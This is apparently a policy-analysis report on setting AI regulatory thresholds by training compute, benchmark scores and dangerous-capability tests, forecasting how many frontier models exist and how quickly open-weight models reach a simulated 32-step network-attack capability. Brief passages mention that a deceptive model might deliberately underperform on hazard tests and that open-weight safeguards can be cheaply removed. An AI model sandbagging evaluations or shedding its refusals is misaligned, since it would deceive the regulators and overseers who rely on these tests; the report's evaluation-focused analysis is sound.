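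Computation at the time of use causes a different problem. A model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers from which a program selects the best. Its capability then depends partly on how much the user spends on each question, so c(m) becomes c(m, s), where s is that spending. Training compute does not measure s, and Erben and colleagues leave computation at the time of use out of thresholds for developers because it arises downstream.

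Enhancements made after training matter more for measuring a fixed hazard level, H, than for identifying the frontier. Heim and Koessler expected them to make models more capable, but rarely to let a small model overtake one trained with far more compute. Some enhancements work better on larger models. If they are right, the order of models stays much the same, and a regulator can still find the leaders by their training compute. But a model behind the frontier that falls short of H at ordinary spending may exceed it for a user who spends a hundred times as much. A regulator with a fixed-hazard target therefore has to decide how much spending to assume before it can say whether any model has reached H.

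### A score built from general benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) combine several benchmarks into one score. They wrote it for the European Commission's research service, to help the service identify models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

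The first step is to choose the tests. They should cover varied general abilities, be public if developers are to run them, and require no more than about $1,000 or three days of one person's work. They must also leave room for improvement, and Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a test saturated once the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. They propose MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard questions that can take an expert over half an hour), the hardest level of the mathematics test MATH, and the programming test HumanEval. They also propose parts of two tests in which models carry out longer software tasks. Their worked example uses the first four tests and 33 models.

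The second step turns four results into one number. For each test i, they take a model's result xᵢ, subtract the average mᵢ across all models and divide by a scale factor sᵢ, so that tests with widely spread results don't dominate. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. With pᵢ as the weight of test i,

score = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

This one sum accounts for 69 percent of the variation among the 33 models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. Multiplied out, it becomes

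score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Anyone can now place a new model on the scale. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 73.5, 43.9, 47.6 and 90.2 percent on the four tests. Entered as fractions, these scores give it about 0.98 on the scale with the rounded weights above and about 0.99 with the exact weights.

The third step is to choose a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an illustration, so any model that scores at least 0.99 counts as having the capabilities in question. Nine of the 33 models meet this threshold, including GPT-4o.

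Tiered testing saves weaker developers from running every test. In the example, a model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no more tests. The next cut-offs are 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH, and only the models that remain take the other tests. The first cut-off leaves 14 of the 33 models. If a model has to clear both of the next two, 11 reach the last stage and nine qualify in the end. Hobbhahn and colleagues stress that the percentages are only illustrative.

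Every six months, the regulator would replace saturated tests and update the threshold to match the most advanced models at the time. Hobbhahn and colleagues intend the threshold to follow the frontier, with newer leaders replacing GPT-4o as the reference and older models dropping out. If GPT-4o remained the reference, the threshold would stay at one level of general capability, and more models would pass it as they improved. By July 2025, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference. In their data, changing the reference to o1-preview, an early version of o1, raises the threshold to 2.79, and only two of the 33 models pass.

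A regulator that uses a fixed level would eventually need new tests. A perfect result on all four current tests gives a score of only 4.90, and the best model in the example already had 3.11, so the tests would eventually stop distinguishing between good models. New tests would have different averages and weights, so a score of 0.99 would no longer mean the same thing. The regulator would have to run GPT-4o on the new tests and use its new score as the fixed level. That requires continued access to GPT-4o, which its developer can withdraw. A model with open weights would be a safer reference, because the regulator could keep its own copy.

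The ranking of the models changed little when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one of the four tests. But this stability does not protect against a badly run test. DeepSeek's R1 came third from last because it kept running out of its allotted tokens before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues report this as a fault in a proof of concept, but a developer could produce the same result on purpose.

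Proponents of benchmark-based thresholds expect reputation to discourage developers from deliberately scoring low, because customers look at these benchmarks and a low score suggests a poor product. If the regulator gets much better results using the methods a developer claims to have used, the regulator's figure would replace the developer's. Reputation probably works well for companies competing to be the best. However, a developer just above the threshold needs to lower its score by only a few hundredths of a point to escape the duties, and few customers would notice.

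### Testing for the danger itself

A general score is a poor substitute for a hazard score because strength in one subject can make up for weakness in another. In the formula above, ten extra percentage points on GPQA-diamond offset a loss of about fourteen on MATH. Two models with the same total may differ greatly in biology, and neither GPQA-diamond nor MATH tests whether a model can plan an attack. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves say that programming tests would be useless for assessing biological capabilities.

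Their testing conditions are also better suited to comparing models than to detecting danger. They prescribe simple prompts and basic tools, which are enough to show relative differences. Someone who wants to misuse a model can try many prompts and add better tools, so testers have to try at least as hard as that person would to find out whether a model has reached H.

Vanschoren (2025), one of the three researchers, addresses this gap in a separate study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. It points out that a model below the frontier on general benchmarks may still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. Finding out requires tests for each hazard, which specialists in that hazard have to help design. Vanschoren considers the tests for hacking quite mature, but several groups are still developing tests for chemical and biological weapons, and work on harmful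 manipulation has barely begun. One survey lists 144 safety tests, but many are very narrow or use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

Some safety tests also measure a model's behaviour rather than its capability. AI Luminate, from MLCommons, assesses how well a model resists prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal output. A model that could explain how to make a weapon but reliably refuses would score well. This result is useful for a model that people can reach only through the developer's servers, but much less useful for an open-weight model, because users can cheaply remove the refusals. A law meant to cover open-weight models with c(m) ≥ H therefore has to specify tests on a version without safeguards. Vanschoren mentions work of this kind on chemical and biological weapons.

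Direct tests are easier to game than general ones because a low score can help a developer's reputation. Customers don't avoid a model for being bad at designing pathogens, and its developer may even advertise the result as proof of safety. Heim and Koessler add that a deceptive model might deliberately underperform without its developer's knowledge. The regulator, or somebody it trusts, therefore needs to be able to repeat the tests. MLCommons keeps some of its prompts private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

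Vanschoren would combine general and direct tests, reserving the most expensive direct tests for models that exceed a general capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This keeps costs down, but the general threshold must not rise with the frontier if the law targets a fixed hazard. In the example with 33 models, replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview as the reference would reduce the number that go on to the direct tests from nine to two. The other seven would be as capable as before, but nobody would have to test them for the hazard unless their developers intended them for a high-risk use.

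## Counting the models and firms at the frontier

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a compute threshold would cover by projecting the total compute available for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes. They did this instead of extrapolating past counts because they expected total compute to be fairly easy to predict and to limit how many large models anyone could train.

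### Dividing a pool of compute

The data come from *Data on AI Models*, a database run by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, was highly cited, had over a million monthly users, cost more than a million dollars to develop or was historically important. Kumar and Manning used 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because models enter the database some months after release.

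Kumar and Manning first estimated how fast total compute grows. The compute used to train notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year. A separate forecast gave 3.4-fold a year for all AI work, combining 2.25-fold growth in the stock of chips with 1.5-fold growth in the share of that stock used for AI. (The 2.25 figure matches AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, in which the stock grows tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027.) They gave the lower rate three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they call subjective, which produces a median of 4.1-fold a year.

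Next, they assigned 40 percent of the compute in 2025 and 2026 to training models for release, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and inference, which means running finished models. Public estimates of this split vary widely, and one they mention puts training at 90 percent in 2024.

The third assumption is the largest run's share of the year's training compute. GPT-3 used 46 percent in 2020, and the largest model of 2022 used 15 percent. For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning drew the share at random from a distribution based on a range of 5 to 50 percent, with a median of about 16 percent.

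Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it took 90 percent of that year's training compute, and models in the next factor of ten took 8.6 percent. Earlier years looked similar, so Kumar and Manning assumed the pattern would continue. For each of these size bands, a program picks random model sizes until it has used up the band's compute. They ran the program 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the medians across the runs, with the range that contains 90 percent of the results in brackets.

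| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10²⁵ FLOP at year's end | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP at year's end | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Total above 10²⁷ FLOP at year's end | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

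A law may cover fewer or more models than these counts include. Kumar and Manning point out, for example, that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model available only in China, and that the EU's rules may not apply to image and video generators. But a law might also apply to companies that modify somebody else's model, which the forecast does not count.

### Why the fixed counts climb

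A simplified version of the method explains most of the table. Let M be the size of the largest run in a year and s its share of that year's training compute, so that total training compute is M/s. Suppose also that a group of models ten times larger gets ten times as much compute, which is the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning use. The number of new models between a lower limit L and the largest run is then about

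n = ln(M/L) / s

For a frontier-connected threshold at one tenth of the largest run, M/L is always 10. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so n is 2.3/s. At the median share of 16 percent, this gives between 14 and 15 models a year, close to the forecast. The formula no longer includes total compute, so the number stays the same however fast the industry grows, as long as the largest run takes the same share.

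For a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP, L stays constant while M grows. If M grows 4.1-fold a year, ln(M/L) rises by 1.4 a year, and each year brings about nine more new models than the year before. The medians in the table show a similar pattern, with 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following years. The total therefore grows by more each year, but more slowly than exponentially.

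The stability of the relative count depends on an assumption about s, the largest run's share. If more developers train at the largest scale, this share falls and the frontier group grows. A share of 50 percent gives about five models a year, while 5 percent gives 46. Kumar and Manning interpret the share as a measure of market concentration, since at most two developers can train at the largest scale when the share is 50 percent, and up to twenty could when it is 5 percent.

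Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 percent range. In 2021, for example, 19 models were within a factor of ten of the largest run, compared with a median prediction of 9 and a range of 5 to 34. This is weaker evidence than the "strong support" they consider it, because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. They also treated all shares between 5 and 50 percent as equally likely in the test, but made small shares more likely in the forecast because they expected more developers to join the frontier. In the formula, that change alone raises the median count near the frontier from about 8 to about 15 a year.

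### What a list of notable models leaves out

Models near the frontier nearly always cost enough to qualify as notable. Models far behind it may be left out of the database because they are cheap and seldom cited. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that probably exceed 10²³ FLOP, only 156 of which Epoch considers notable. It warns that two to three orders of magnitude behind the frontier, the true number of models could be four or more times its projection.

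The gaps in the database affect a fixed threshold more each year. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, three models exceed 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would then be three orders of magnitude below the frontier, and the database misses most models that far behind. The median forecast of 165 models above the threshold is therefore probably too low. Many of the missing models would belong to followers, the developers that matter most to a legislature with a fixed-hazard target. The relative count is less affected, although it still omits models that developers keep secret.

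The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a reasoning model built from V3, as one model. A law that counted every adapted version separately could cover many more.

### Two more projections from the same data

Epoch AI's own projection, published in May 2025, works in the opposite direction, starting with the largest run, which it derives from hardware spending, chip prices and training length. It then projects how many notable models appear each year and how many are near the top, and fits the historical spread of sizes to those numbers. In the median case, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models grows 18 percent.

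Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. The projections differ more a year later, when Epoch AI has about 80 models and Kumar and Manning have 47. By 2030 Epoch AI expects 235. Its conservative case, in which spending levels off and only one or two developers keep up, gives 61 models by 2030. Its aggressive case, in which investors pay for a trillion-dollar computing cluster, gives 528.

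The projections disagree more about how many models will be near the frontier. Epoch AI expects 11 new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run in 2030, but its conservative case has 3 and its aggressive case 56. The historical trend is weak, with a median of three such models a year since 2010. Kumar and Manning's forecast of a steady 14 to 16 models is therefore one of several plausible forecasts, and a regulator that adopts a frontier-connected threshold should not assume its workload will stay constant.

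Erben and colleagues also used Epoch AI's data to forecast that 25 to 2,007 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by August 2026. The upper end is hard to reconcile with the supply of compute. Kumar and Manning put the training compute of all notable models in 2023 at 1.35×10²⁶ FLOP. If that grew 4.1-fold a year, the models of 2023 to 2026 would together use about 1.2×10²⁸ FLOP, but 2,007 models above 10²⁵ would need at least 2×10²⁸. Reaching 2,007 models would require growth to stay close to the old rate of 6.3-fold a year, with much of the compute going to models only just above the threshold. The width of the range shows that a regulator can predict little from a few years of counts unless the forecast is also constrained by total compute.

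Since all three projections rely on one database, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Comparing them with later counts is a better test.

### Checking the forecasts

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that probably used less but might not have. The latest models on the list date from around the middle of 2025. A total between 33 and 55 at that time fits Kumar and Manning's forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of the year, and is already above the lowest figure in Erben and colleagues' range.

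The count is partly guesswork. Epoch AI rates only 9 of its 33 entries as high-precision and calls 10 speculative, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where a developer published too little, Epoch AI often inferred a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method wrongly put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the EU's threshold, estimating 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 7.9×10²⁴.

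Nobody outside the companies can repeat the exercise for 2026. Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data after early 2025 on the training compute of closed frontier models, whose developers keep the weights private. Outsiders therefore can't properly test Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, or Epoch AI's forecast of 30. A regulator can require developers to report their compute, but a legislature choosing a threshold now has to work with counts that are more than a year old.

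One estimate can also move a frontier-connected threshold a long way. Before February 2025, the largest training run on the list was Gemini Ultra's, at 5×10²⁵ FLOP, so every model above 10²⁵ was within a factor of ten of the frontier. Then xAI released Grok-3, trained with an estimated 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold at one tenth of the largest run would have risen about ninefold, to 4.6×10²⁵, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B would all have fallen below it.

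### From models to firms

A company may release several frontier models a year, and it can often use the same staff and safety framework for all of them. Counting firms is therefore a better way to estimate how many organisations must comply, but a regulator can better estimate how much testing it must review by counting models.

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. If the threshold is one tenth of Grok-3's compute, six models with numerical estimates meet it, and they come from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Another eight models have no numerical estimate, but all are from OpenAI or Google, so the frontier group contains between 6 and 14 models from five firms. Some of the estimates are close to the threshold, so the number of firms is also approximate.

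The same five companies had the most computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI measures capacity in NVIDIA H100 chip equivalents. The last column of the table shows how long a tenth of each company's capacity would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, assuming that each chip can perform 9.9×10¹⁴ operations a second and that training achieves 40 percent of that rate.

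| Developer | Capacity, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 18 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 25 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 29 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 48 |

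All five could therefore train several models above 10²⁶ FLOP in a year while using most of their chips for other work, so a threshold at that level can no longer be used to tell which of them is ahead.

It may not keep others out either. Epoch AI estimates that the five together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the rest ran recommendation systems and other software unrelated to frontier models, and some went to smaller developers of language models. Ownership of compute is a poor guide to who trains models with it, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of all AI compute by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of theirs.

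Compute may become more concentrated among the largest AI developers. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the biggest developers get most of the new compute, fewer firms will be able to train models with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. But Epoch AI doubts that the two companies can keep growing faster than the industry for many years, and a slowdown would give others time to catch up.

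### How close the leaders are

Benchmark scores measure how well firms' models perform, not just whether the firms have enough compute to compete. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, two points represent about seven weeks of progress.

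The ranking changes with the subject. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164 in software engineering, while Astra set a record in mathematics. The leading model would have been different under a law that defined the frontier by a general score than under one that used only programming, which is closer to the skills needed for hacking. Epoch AI's index scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks, so a model that a company uses only internally has no score.

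A wider margin brings more countries into the frontier group. Epoch AI reports that every model to lead the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with gaps from 4 to 14 months. A six-month margin would usually exclude Chinese developers. The one-year margin in *Frontier AI Auditing* would usually include them, although China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

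The gap can disappear on single benchmarks. In November 2026, one leaderboard in *All evaluations*, from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, ranked Alibaba's Qwen4 Max seventh, ahead of entries from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. Only 40 points separated eighth place from fifteenth, and each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. Claude Fable 5.1 appeared twice because Artificial Analysis had tested it at two levels of effort, so a count of entries overstates the number of models.

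### A small group with changing members

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. After February 2024, the lead changed 17 times and a model typically held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In many of these changes, the lead passed between models from the same company. Of the first five reasoning models to set a record on Epoch AI's list, four came from OpenAI and one from Google. The lead can therefore change often while the same few firms remain near the top.

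A law that covered only the current leader would bind each developer for a few weeks at a time, which is too short for a serious evaluation. With a margin of a year, or about 14 points on the index, firms that take turns in the lead all stay covered. The margin also makes small errors in the scores matter less, except for developers near the edge of the margin.

The firms at the frontier change over several years. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning cited three newcomers to the frontier, xAI, Inflection and Mistral, as a reason to expect more developers there. Of the three, only xAI was among the five firms with the most compute at the end of 2025. The largest Inflection and Mistral models on Epoch AI's list used less than a twentieth of the compute of xAI's Grok-3. That only one of the three stayed at the frontier is some reason to doubt the assumption behind the forecast of 14 to 16 models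 a year.

Which developers count as frontier also depends on what a regulator measures. Epoch AI selected its five developers for their computing capacity. According to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), a full list of frontier developers would include less well-resourced ones with competitive models, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. Conversely, Meta had more compute than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as still spending heavily to catch up.

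A frontier-relative law needs a test that new firms can meet and old ones can stop meeting, rather than a list of named companies, even if it never covers more than half a dozen firms at once. A list written when GPT-4 came out would have omitted xAI, which had not yet released a model, and one that included Inflection a year later would soon have been out of date.

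## Estimating how fast a dangerous capability spreads

How fast the hazard group grows depends on the lag between the leading developers and everyone else. A drafter needs an estimate of that lag to judge how much time defenders have and how soon hazardous models will come from developers that a frontier-relative law may not cover.

### How a capability reaches other developers

A follower can train a comparable model from scratch once it can afford to. According to Pilz and colleagues, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the cost.

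Distillation can be cheaper still, but it transfers only what appears in the stronger model's answers. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their gains (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

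Safeguards on the stronger model may affect which abilities spread to models trained on its outputs. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its open-weight model Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. K3 does well on general benchmarks but much less well at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a training set made from its models' answers would contain few examples of it. If that is right, the filters slow the spread of the capability as well as its misuse. But the accusation is unproven, and K3 may do worse at writing such attacks simply because they are harder than the tasks in general benchmarks.

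Publishing a model's weights immediately gives its capabilities to anyone with the hardware to run it. Other developers can then train the model further to add abilities or remove its refusals. Some companies also let customers partly retrain a model that stays on the company's servers, so the company can still withdraw access. Anyone who steals the weights can use the model as if they had been published. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

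A follower can also compensate for a weaker model by using more computation on each task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help if success is partly a matter of luck, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

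### What cheaper training alone would predict

Pilz and colleagues break the falling cost of training into two steps:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The function fₕ converts spending i into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance p. By the paper's figures, the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year. Every nine months, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together these cut the cost of a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The training cost of the image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 fell at nearly the same rate.

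They illustrate the spread of a capability with three developers whose budgets stay constant. A large investor reaches a dangerous capability first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the large investor may have discovered a second dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues put no dates on these steps, but a constant rate of improvement would give a lag of

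L = ln(S/s) / ln(k)

Here S is what the leader spent on the first model with the capability, s is what the follower can spend, and k is the factor by which the cost falls each year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. With k at 3.6, a company with $10 million would need about 22 months to match a $100 million model, and an individual with $10,000 would need about seven years. If the company doubled its budget every year, its wait would fall to 14 months.

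The constant budgets are the first of three simplifications that Pilz and colleagues later drop. Leaders' budgets grow faster than others', which increases S/s for each new capability and lengthens the lag. The second simplification is that everyone benefits equally from better methods. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4. When methods are kept secret, they reach others only through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs, which also lengthens the lag. The third simplification is that developers can use only models they trained themselves. Distillation, open weights and theft all break that assumption and can shorten the lag to almost nothing.

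In recent models, the shortcuts seem to have outweighed the obstacles. According to data from Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and used an estimated 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 therefore came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. Better methods alone would have taken about 27 months to produce an elevenfold saving if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and 16 months if it improved sixfold each year.

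Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. But even at the sixfold rate, the GPT-5 estimate would have to be about five times too high for efficiency alone to explain the result. Distillation may account for part of the difference. Moonshot may also have tuned its model to public benchmarks, or GPT-5 may have used more compute than its score required. Since nobody outside the companies can separate these causes, a regulator can learn the lag only by measuring it from the models themselves.

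### Measuring the lag

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated for Epoch AI how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the open-weight model with the highest index score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. A similar comparison for January 2023 to October 2025 had given a lag of three months.

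The result depends on what "significantly better" means. Edwards and Emberson repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of these samples. This generous test favours models with few or erratic results, because a very uncertain score will exceed the leader's in more samples. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. The gap in points also supports the longer estimate. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, or almost seven months of progress at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year.

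Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores, and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that people who test open-weight models privately may rely on hosting companies that run them badly, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

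AISI's July 2026 comparison uses only hacking tasks, so it comes closer to measuring a hazard than a general index does. Its first part has 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need more than ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

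The second part uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, so AISI's summary figure of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 on both parts. The figure doesn't fit V4-Pro's result on the range, which was worse than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

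AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so in this field the gap had narrowed. It thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open-weight models, because the testers did not try special methods of improving their performance, and it warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an example of how much the lag depends on the task. On a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

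The engineer Sebastian Raschka tracked how far individual open-weight releases lagged behind proprietary models from May 2024 to December 2026. Because many indices change their tests, he used only the first version of one index. Most releases were two to six months behind, according to *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* from the news aggregator HeadTopics.

| Measurement | Open-weight models | What it compares | Lag |
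|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The best on each day | General index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 70 hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Progress through one attack | just under 7 months |
| AISI, cyber range | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Progress through one attack | more than 7 months |
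| Raschka, in HeadTopics | DeepSeek-R1 | General index, fixed version | 130 days |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Kimi K3 | General index, fixed version | 95 days |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index, fixed version | 64 days |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Amazon Ergo | General index, fixed version | 175 days |

For a fixed-hazard target, the shortest of these lags matters more than the average, because a single open-weight model above the hazard level gives everyone access. An average over all open-weight releases is useful for other purposes, such as estimating how many developers a regulator will have to supervise.

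### The 32-step attack

The ability to complete a simulated attack on a company network has a public record good enough to test these estimates. AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to imitate such an attack on a network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

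Another closed developer, OpenAI, followed almost immediately with GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. It was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to April gives a date between August and November 2026 for the first open-weight model to do the same. In June, AISI official Andrew Strait estimated that open-weight models were five to seven months behind the leaders (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*), which would give September to November. AISI warned that its measured lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

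The first success came earlier than either estimate. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 soon after Moonshot released it on 16 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. K3 was then available only through a hosted service, but Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that it has since done so. If Moonshot kept to that schedule, the lag was between three and four months.

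| Model | Released | Weights | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | closed | First to complete it |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | open | Step 11 on average |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | open | Step 17 on average, complete in 1 of 10 attempts |
| Leading US models, as of July 2026 | various | closed | Step 28.5 on average, with the best two complete in 6 and 7 of 10 |

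K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so its long-run success rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 31 percent, so ten runs are too few to show that a model lacks the capability. If K3's true rate is one in ten, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, as in the simulation. On a real network, the owner might notice the first failure.

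Whether K3 reached the hazard level therefore depends on how the law defines it. If H means completing this attack at least once in ten attempts, K3 reached it in July. If H means completing it in at least half of all attempts, K3 probably did not reach it, while the two best closed models probably did. A definition that mentions only the ability to attack a company network autonomously would not settle whether K3 reached it. The law or the regulator has to specify the success rate, the number of attempts and the computation allowed per attempt.

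Other tests of K3 give a less alarming result. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench measures whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI found that the leading models could run code of their choosing on the target in about 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did so in none. K3 scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 but had no verified success on the hardest set of tasks. If H required the ability to take over a target through a browser flaw, K3 would still have been below it when it finished the simulated attack.

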